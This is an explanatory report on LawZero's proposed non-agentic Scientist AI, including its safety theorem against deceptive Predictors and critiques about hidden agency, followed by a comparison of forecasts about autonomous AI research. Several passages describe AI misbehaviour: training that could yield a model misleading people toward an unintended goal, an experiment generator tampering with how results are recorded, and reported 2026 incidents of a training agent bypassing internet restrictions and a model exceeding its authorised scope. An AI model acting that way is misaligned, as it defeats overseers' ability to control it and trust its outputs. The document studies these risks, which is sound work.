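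prior × likelihood

A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so simpler theories start out more probable. The likelihood is the chance of seeing the existing data if the theory is true. Here, the theory involving a second protein takes one more bit to state than the others.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Weight | Chance that removing K reduces scarring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
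| K causes the scarring | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Scarring raises K | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Another protein causes both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10% |

The inference machine averages the theories' predictions:

0.5 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 10% = 50%

A scientist who considered only the leading theory might start developing a drug, even though removing K has only a 50% chance of helping.

The same weights help to choose an experiment. Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment generator that favours experiments with high information gain, meaning those likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

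information gain = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty that would remain if scientists knew the right theory

If biologists remove the gene for K from mice, there is a 50% chance that scarring falls, so the result has one bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin toss. If they knew which theory was right, they could predict the result with 90% confidence, which would leave 0.47 bits. The experiment is therefore expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. Measuring K in another 100 patients would provide none if all three theories predict the same levels.

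The system would create its own examples to train the generator. It would pick a candidate experiment and a relevant theory, then sample a result that the theory predicts. A separate network would learn from many such examples to estimate information gain quickly, so the generator would not have to simulate every combination of theory and result.

### Where a person must act

| Step | What Scientist AI does | What a person must do |
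|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | Nothing | Choose the disease and ask about K |
| 2. Prepare the data | Records measurements as facts and published conclusions as claims | Supply any unpublished data |
| 3. Explain | Proposes and weighs the three theories | Nothing |
| 4. Predict | Gives a 50% chance that removing K helps | Nothing |
| 5. Propose experiments | Suggests the mouse experiment and screens out dangerous ones | Choose an experiment, settle the details and obtain ethics approval |
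| 6. Run the experiment | Nothing | Breed the mice and measure the scarring |
| 7. Update | Recalculates the weights | Check the result and add it to the data |
| 8. Decide | Estimates the chance that a drug would work | Start a drug programme, run another experiment or stop |

If scarring falls in the mice without K, the weight of the theory that K causes scarring rises from 50% to 90%. If it doesn't fall, that weight drops to 10%, and the theory about another protein becomes the most heavily weighted, at 54%. The biologists would have a reason to look for a different target.

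The update in step 7 may be slower than it looks. The 2026 design adds new observations to the data set for a later training run, so the current Predictor does not learn from them. Scientists could instead include the result in their next question, but nobody has shown how well this would work over a long series of experiments.

### Duration and throughput

Scientist AI would make steps 3 and 4 much faster but would not speed up the mouse experiment. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' 36-month example, if scientists kept a quarter of the cognitive work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, their share would take six months. The laboratory work would still take 12 months, so the project would last about 18 months, half its original length.

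Choosing better experiments could also shorten the laboratory work. If the 12 laboratory months consist of three four-month rounds, and choosing experiments by information gain makes one round unnecessary, the project would take about 14 months, a speedup of 2.5. An autonomous researcher that chose experiments equally well would save the same round, so its remaining advantage would be avoiding the six months of human thinking.

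A scientist who spends six months instead of 24 on the thinking in each project could run about four times as many projects, given enough technicians and laboratory space. Scientist AI would therefore plausibly make projects two to three times as fast and let each scientist run several times as many. This estimate relies on the untested assumption that Scientist AI would do cognitive work as fast as the best systems Hebenstreit and colleagues found.

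### What the 2026 paper proves

Scientists could spend less time on each project if they trusted the system's answers. One reason for distrust is that training might produce a system that misleads people in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues argue that two features of a Predictor's training make this unlikely.

One claimed benefit is contextualisation, which separates facts from claims. If a journal article states that K causes scarring, the data record only that the article makes this claim. The Predictor has to estimate separately the probability that K really causes scarring. It should therefore learn to explain why people write things rather than imitate them. This could be useful in biology, where published findings often conflict.

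The other feature is consequence invariance. Training may reward a Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but not for what happens after people act on its answers. If the biologists developed a drug against K and it succeeded, training could not use that success to reward the Predictor for recommending K.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause serious harm even with a safety check on its answers. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far they are from the training objective:

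probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result matters only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, which few Predictors would give by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is an empirical finding. An accidental link between good predictions and dangerous behaviour would raise C. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and that the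 paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of a Predictor. The paper separately shows that, given enough computing power, the Predictor would approach the probabilities justified by its data and prior. If the data on K were poor, a perfectly honest Predictor could still recommend the wrong target. The proof therefore doesn't cover most of what biologists would need to know about the Predictor's scientific value.

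### Whether choosing experiments is already planning

Critics doubt that a system can guide research without being an agent. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, which accompanied the 2025 paper, one commenter argued that Scientist AI becomes an agent as soon as anyone runs the experiments it suggests. Another pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone makes the moves it rates highest.

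A defender of the proposal replied that a dangerous agent chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, even if people try to prevent it, whereas an oracle (a system that only answers questions) chooses its outputs because they are true. The Predictor's 50% estimate for K would be the same whether the biologists planned to develop a drug or abandon the project. The defender also described agency as a spectrum. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards distant real-world outcomes than if it rewards only the answer itself.

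This reply works well for predictions but less well for experiments, because the information from an experiment comes from what happens when someone runs it. A system that favours information gain might in principle propose tampering with the source of the information, for example by changing how a result is recorded. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments. They would also have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

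A sequence of experiments raises a further problem. Before biologists can test mice without K, they have to breed them, which may take months and reveals nothing about the three theories. A generator that scored each step separately would give breeding an information gain of zero. Either the biologists or the generator must therefore look several steps ahead. If the biologists do, they do more of the thinking themselves. If the generator does, by scoring whole sequences, it is planning in the ordinary sense. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agents, because a plan may include harmful subgoals even if the system has no goals of its own.

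Humans could still control the planning. A scientist who reads a six-step plan can reject a step, and a second copy of Scientist AI could estimate the risk of each one. But one commenter expects many people to act on the answers directly, for example by asking which code to put into a robot and then running it unread. The protection a written plan offers depends on how carefully people read it, and careful reading takes some of the time that the system saves.

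### When users turn the predictor into an agent

People could also add agency deliberately. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could write a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answer and includes the result in the next question. In the example, this would mean connecting step 5 to a laboratory robot and step 7 to the robot's measurements, which would make the system a closed loop at level 3 on King's scale.

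Research groups would have a strong reason to wrap Scientist AI in a program that lets it act as an agent, because experiments would no longer have to wait for a person between them. The faster the wrapped version is, the harder it becomes to keep people using the unwrapped one. Bengio and colleagues propose safety checks by another copy of Scientist AI, security measures around access, and laws, and they say technical measures alone cannot solve the problem.

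Their proposal also allows some automation. They think people might safely operate narrow agents, such as a drug-discovery robot, that know only one field or can take only a few kinds of action. Scientist AI could check such a robot's actions. This could recover much of the lost speed in standardized work, such as screening compounds, but would help less with a mouse study that needs unplanned decisions.

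LawZero itself is studying agentic extensions of Scientist AI. In the 2026 design, ordinary code would handle actions such as searching and using tools, with a check on each answer before release. Auditors could read this code, which distinguishes the design from an agent whose goals emerge during training. But the defender in the LessWrong discussion conceded that such code could in principle produce an agent as dangerous as one that learned to pursue distant outcomes. The proposal's main advantage may therefore be that people can choose how much agency to add.

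### Whether a system that only predicts can keep up

Other critics think the design gives up too much ability. The post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so LawZero would always be behind companies that let their AI explore. It also argues on theoretical grounds that when K and scarring occur together, observation alone can't show, without further assumptions, whether either causes the other or something else causes both.

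One commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system relying on what people had written would be an index of existing knowledge and not a scientist.

The theoretical argument is weaker than it appears, because the AI need not be the one who intervenes. The mouse experiment distinguishes between the theories whether a biologist or an autonomous system runs it, and Scientist AI can learn from the result, as well as from interventions that scientists have already published. The practical argument is stronger, because an agent can run thousands of short computer experiments in a day and learn from each one, while a system that waits for a person to run them learns more slowly. The disadvantage is therefore probably larger in AI research than in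 animal studies, where everyone waits months for results.

A LessWrong commenter added that agency may make an AI more capable for a given amount of computing power. If so, a non-agentic system would need more computing power to find a cure for cancer, and the extra computing power might make unintended agency more likely. The commenter thought researchers might need experiments to find out how these effects balance.

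The post also raises the concern that an honest system, if asked how to cure cancer, might recommend building an agent to do it. A safety check could block that answer, or a scientist could ignore it. But if the recommendation were correct, an agent would be a faster way to find a cure than the non-agentic system.

### Human attention

Even if Scientist AI works as planned, scientists will have to choose which of its proposed experiments to run, so their attention will limit the number of projects, as it does in the economic models of AI that only advises.

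Accurate probabilities could reduce the attention scientists spend on each choice. Suppose Scientist AI assesses 1,000 possible drug targets, giving 900 of them a 1% chance of being useful and the other 100 a 30% chance. If those probabilities are right, about 39 targets are useful, and 30 of them are in the smaller group. Biologists who examined only that group would miss about nine useful targets, but they would find one for about every three they studied, compared with one for every 26 if they examined all 1,000.

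The attention saved depends on the AI's calibration. If it is well calibrated, about 30% of the targets it gives a 30% chance of being useful will be useful. An AI that is overconfident about poor targets would lead people to waste attention on them. Autonomous researchers could also benefit from good probabilities, so calibration narrows the gap in throughput only if people kept checking because they lacked trust.

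Scientist AI's safety checks would not remove the need for scientific judgement. They can estimate whether an experiment might harm someone, but a harmless experiment may still not be worth a year of laboratory time. Bengio and colleagues accept that people would keep making such decisions. They argue that science can gain a lot from Scientist AI without the risks of highly capable agents, even if it is not the fastest option.

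### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero has published the theory of Scientist AI but no complete system. The Predictor's training depends on contextualisation, but the 2026 paper lists the requirements for it without giving a finished algorithm. In the short term, the 2025 paper proposes the less ambitious step of adapting an existing language model to estimate the risks of other AI systems' actions. A new system would be trained from scratch later.

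One paper that LawZero lists among its research tests whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Researchers altered the activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could often identify it perfectly. This is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but not to whether Scientist AI would help a biologist.

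Scientist AI needs a Predictor whose direct answers match the average over the theories. In the example, its estimate of the chance that removing K helps should be 50%. Researchers outside the design work have started to examine this property. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models already have it without special training. Its introduction cites earlier findings that the models' probabilities break simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%. These failures suggest that a language model with a few added instructions would be a poor substitute for the proposed Predictor.

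LawZero has the resources to build more. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are providing C$300 million for researchers and computing. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that the system will first be used to monitor other AI systems, so scientific uses will probably come later.

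No published study appears to have measured a research speedup from Scientist AI, and neither the 2025 paper's section on science nor LawZero's announcement of the 2026 paper gives a numerical forecast of one. The best evidence that non-agentic AI can help science comes from other systems, such as AlphaFold, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Scientist AI would have to weigh theories across whole fields, a broader task than AlphaFold's prediction of one kind of result.

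LawZero could test part of the claim before it has a complete system. It could ask a prototype to predict the results of experiments finished after its training data ended, and compare its probabilities with those of specialists and an ordinary language model. It could also give two groups of biologists the same question and budget, let only one group use the experiment generator, and count how many experiments each needed to reach the right answer. The second test would measure the part of the speedup that comes from choosing better experiments, which doesn't require autonomy.

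## Whether fast and slow forecasts differ mainly about autonomy

Scientist AI would leave people to choose the experiments, while the fastest forecasts assume AI researchers that do not wait for anyone's approval. Fast and slow forecasters might therefore disagree mainly about autonomy. If so, forecasters who agree on when autonomous AI researchers will arrive should also roughly agree on what happens next. This can be checked because several research teams have asked forecasters to assume very capable AI and then predict its effects.

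### Invention, products and diffusion

The best-known slow view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion spreads the products through society, first as individuals try them and later as people and organisations change how they work. Each process has its own timescale, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden jump in what people do with them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind AI's abilities, because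 there are limits to how fast institutions and regulators can change.

They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They describe a future in which people and advanced AI divide the work, and much of the human work is controlling the AI. In that future, AI would therefore have limited autonomy in research even if it became very good at it.

Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and some users found it disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this reaction strange and write that anyone persuaded by the disappointment may not have understood the thesis, which does not depend on models ceasing to improve. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

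How fast people adopt AI is a better test of the thesis than what models can do, because weak models do not support the thesis, strong ones do not refute it, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 count as invention under it. The evidence on adoption is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI spread faster than the personal computer did. Software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years. In healthcare, AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. That delay is much shorter than decades, but it applies to one kind of tool, not to a reorganisation of medicine.

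The thesis probably applies more to the results of research than to research itself. A laboratory can start using AlphaFold without waiting for society to change, but a new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and health systems before it helps many patients.

### Broad automation instead of research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend a different view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They point out that many people in the AI industry expect AI to change the economy mainly by automating research, and that biology, neuroscience and economics research make up three of the five benefits in Amodei's essay. Erdil and Barnett disagree for two reasons:

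- Research and development has historically contributed only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, so speeding it up would affect a fairly small part of growth.
- Researchers spend most of their time on things other than reasoning. Their jobs require agency, the ability to work with more than text, and coherence over long stretches of work. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which together are worth far more than research.

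The argument that AI won't replace researchers without also replacing other workers makes autonomy more important. This argument is weaker for parts of research that a computer can check, such as coding, which AI could automate years before most other jobs.

Erdil and Barnett also make a claim about economic value, while Amodei makes one about medical progress. GDP captures little medical progress, so both could be right.

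On this view, AI can arrive slowly and still have large effects. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, say in the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that they do not expect highly capable AI until 2045 or later. They also consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, implausible. But they expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, which means growth of 41% to 100% a year. Barnett expects the transformation in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 or more, and they disagree largely about how hard it is to give AI agency.

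### Automated coders and the fastest feasible pace

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach particular stages of automation. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, which an AI reaches when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

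An Automated Coder is not necessarily an autonomous researcher, because people could still decide what to build and which experiments matter, as they do at OpenAI today. A later milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to Amodei's "powerful AI".

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead introduce a simple way to estimate the date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

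months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19, so this takes 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with the present uplift and the doubling time, counting from the update's publication in August 2026.

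| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months until 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months (from Anthropic's staff surveys) | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x (upper METR figure) | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x (lower METR figure) | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

Even the most pessimistic estimate of today's uplift moves the date by only two years, because exponential growth quickly makes up the difference. The result depends far more on whether the doubling continues. The doubling would slow if the last coding tasks turned out to be much harder than the rest and became bottlenecks.

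The full forecast combines this method with two others, which extrapolate METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him about the same answer. However, he chose the parameters by judgement, and the forecasters acknowledge in the update's notes that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also estimate that AI is progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

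The AI Futures Project now says its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Developers have since reported pauses that break this assumption. On August 18, two days after the project's update, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

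OpenAI stopped more work in September. It paused training of its top models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By late November, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer timelines update.

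After the pauses, people can no longer read the forecast as a prediction of what will happen, though the pauses don't show that it was wrong. A single pause matters little, since stopping all progress for a month would delay the Automated Coder by only a month. Repeated waits, like the one Anthropic plans before each new model helps build its successors, could slow the trend. If they lengthened the doubling time from five months to six, the time until the Automated Coder would grow from 21 months to about 25.

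Several of these delays also happened because AI agents acted without authorisation. More autonomy can therefore slow AI development as well as speed it up, and a forecast of the fastest feasible pace leaves this effect out.

### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but its questions rarely isolate autonomy.

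Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the forecast as 60% by 2040. An AI working alone and a mathematician using AI as a tool would both count. Within about a year, OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis while steering Claude. The panel appears to have been too cautious about mathematics, but it did not forecast whether AI would succeed by working alone or by assisting a mathematician.

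The panel's question defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert sees an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. An AI could meet this definition even if a person approved every step of its work.

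Recent results suggest that these forecasts may also be too slow. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos in May, before the survey closed.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, come closer to asking about autonomy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, using three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

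- In the slow scenario, AI assists people, for example by writing literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student.
- In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator, and autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers can shorten projects of several years to months or even days.

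The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. Autonomy increases from one scenario to the next, but so do intelligence, reliability and skill with robots. Someone who expects the rapid scenario to change the world may therefore expect this because of the robots rather than the autonomous researchers.

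Forecasters can also misread such scenarios, and so can the people who report the answers. In an earlier question, panellists forecast what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, which differs from how likely each scenario is. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that the institute had presented the answers misleadingly, and the institute corrected its report.

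### The views side by side

The table summarises the main views. Amodei's entry combines his 2024 and 2026 essays, and Jones and Tonetti's entry describes their growth model.

| View | When autonomy arrives | Whether AI replaces researchers | Physical limits | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Possibly around 2027 | Yes, throughout the research process | Hold biology to about a tenfold speedup | Slows results, but not beyond 5 to 10 years |
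| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder around 2028 for Kokotajlo, if nothing slows developers | In coding first, in all cognitive work later | Computing power and time to retrain models | Outside the forecast |
| Erdil | 2045 or later | Yes, and most other workers too | Bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | Fast once automation is broad |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No single threshold | People keep control | Not the main argument | Decades in safety-critical fields |
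| Jones and Tonetti | The hardest tasks come last, over decades | Yes within a task, but tasks are strong complements (0.3) | Act as weak links | Only through the historical pace of automation |
| Economists in Karger's survey | 14% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 | No separate question | Energy, chips and data centres | Main reason for modest growth |

Fast forecasters assume that coding labour can't fully replace computing power for experiments. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats the two as slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Ten times as much coding labour therefore brings less than ten times as much research. The forecast is fast mainly because automation comes early and computing power keeps growing.

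Past accuracy doesn't show which view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as people who expected it later. One year of benchmark scores is also weak evidence of whether an AI that does well on them will transform research.

### If everyone assumes the same AI

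Two studies had people with different views make forecasts while assuming the same AI. One was a pilot that METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute, the pilot's measure of AI progress, counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

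The participants then answered again, assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, according to the METR write-up, while the experts barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18%, without saying which group they mean.

The table sets these results beside forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049 from Karger's survey.

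| Forecast | Group | Without the assumption | With the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years of AI progress in two | Experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| | Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |
| | Gap | 12 points | 2.5 points |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| | Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| | Gap | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

For AI progress, the gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about four-fifths when both groups assumed the same AI research ability. This suggests that the superforecasters were less optimistic mainly because they doubted that AI would soon handle month-long projects. If their medians can be treated as one person's probabilities, they gave such AI at most a 44% chance (8/18), and less if they thought acceleration was possible without it. The experts either thought such AI was almost certain or expected it to make little difference.

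Some of the disagreement returned under a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts among the participants then considered the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, a couple of different answers could have changed any of these medians, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

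Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the effects of AI. METR also asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they remained far apart. The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent such events.

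The same pattern is clearer in the GDP forecasts, where the gap between economists and AI experts more than tripled when both assumed rapid AI progress. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven diffusion, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. In a statistical breakdown of the disagreement, Karger and colleagues found that people disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, not because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

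Erdil and Besiroglu expect 41% or more after broad automation, far above even the AI experts' 5.3%. But they expect AI capable of that automation at least 15 years later than it arrives in the survey's rapid scenario, so people who expect autonomy later do not necessarily expect it to matter less.

### Deaths from disease

Forecasts about health are closer to Amodei's claims. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from the summer of 2026, panellists predicted deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly by 2030, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The same experts expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario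 and 95 in the rapid one.

If deaths fell at the slow scenario's pace until 2030, they would then have to fall about five times as fast to reach 500,000 by 2050. With a tenfold speedup, they would reach that number by about 2040. If the panel's rapid scenario includes autonomous researchers, as Karger's does, the experts accept a premise much like Amodei's but expect roughly half the acceleration.

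Many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be decisive soon, and blamed poverty and inadequate health systems for the remaining deaths. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, but many people still die because they don't get treatment in time. So Amodei could be right that AI will find cures for most major diseases by 2036, and the panel could still be right about how many people will die in 2050. Hebenstreit's eight biomedical researchers had a similar worry about how fast scientists could absorb AI's findings.

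### If only autonomy changes

The reverse test changes only how much people do. Suppose a discovery needs ten years of research, as a chain of projects like the 36-month example, and people then take some time to put it to use. With the most capable AI, the research takes 2.6 years if people still do a quarter of the thinking (3.8 times as fast) and one year if they do none of it (10 times as fast). The time to put the discovery to use is the same in both cases.

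| Time to put the discovery to use | Without AI | Capable AI, people keep a quarter of the thinking | Capable AI, fully autonomous | Gain from autonomy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 2.6 years | 1 year | 2.6x |
| 2 years | 12 years | 4.6 years | 3 years | 1.5x |
| 20 years | 30 years | 22.6 years | 21 years | 1.1x |

Autonomy saves 1.6 years compared with keeping scientists in charge. If diffusion takes 20 years, that is a small part of a total of more than 22 years, but if there is no diffusion delay, it is more than half of the total. Two forecasters who expect different delays could therefore agree completely about what autonomous researchers can do and still disagree about whether they are worth having.

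The row without a delay fits AI research best, because a company can use a better training method as soon as it finds one. The row with a 20-year delay fits the safety-critical fields that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Biology contains both kinds of work. A new laboratory technique can spread within a couple of years, while a treatment may take much longer to reach most patients.

The example covers only how long one discovery takes. Autonomous researchers could also make many more discoveries at once, all of which would reach patients after the 20 years. Diffusion would then delay the benefits without permanently limiting them, unless regulators and hospitals can handle only a fixed number of new treatments each year. But within the five to ten years of Amodei's forecast, a 20-year delay would leave patients with almost none of the benefit, however many discoveries were made.

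### Which disagreements come down to autonomy

The disagreement between Erdil and Barnett is almost entirely about autonomy. They agree about what broad automation would do, but not about how soon AI will have the agency for it. Autonomy also explains much of the gap between Erdil and Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 when Epoch AI compared them. If Erdil came to expect capable agents by then, he would presumably expect very fast economic growth in the 2030s. He and Lifland would still disagree about an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether AI research can speed up without a matching increase in computing power. In METR's pilot, the experts and superforecasters differed about the speed of AI progress mostly because they differed about month-long research.

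Autonomy explains much less of the difference between Amodei's forecast and those of the economists in Karger's survey. The economists who assumed AI that surpasses people at most tasks still predicted growth similar to that of the decades after the Second World War.

Jones and Tonetti fall in between, because an autonomous AI researcher would remove some of the weak links they describe but not those in physical work.

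Amodei's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is harder to classify, because an AI may be able to work alone before anyone lets it. Suppose both sides agreed that an AI could run a drug programme without supervision. Amodei would expect companies to use it that way within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect regulators, insurers and hospitals to keep requiring human approval for much longer. They would then disagree about how much research autonomy AI will have in practice because they expect institutions to behave differently, not because they disagree about the AI's abilities. A benchmark of what an AI can do alone can't settle this, so records of how many approvals companies and regulators drop as AI improves would be better evidence.
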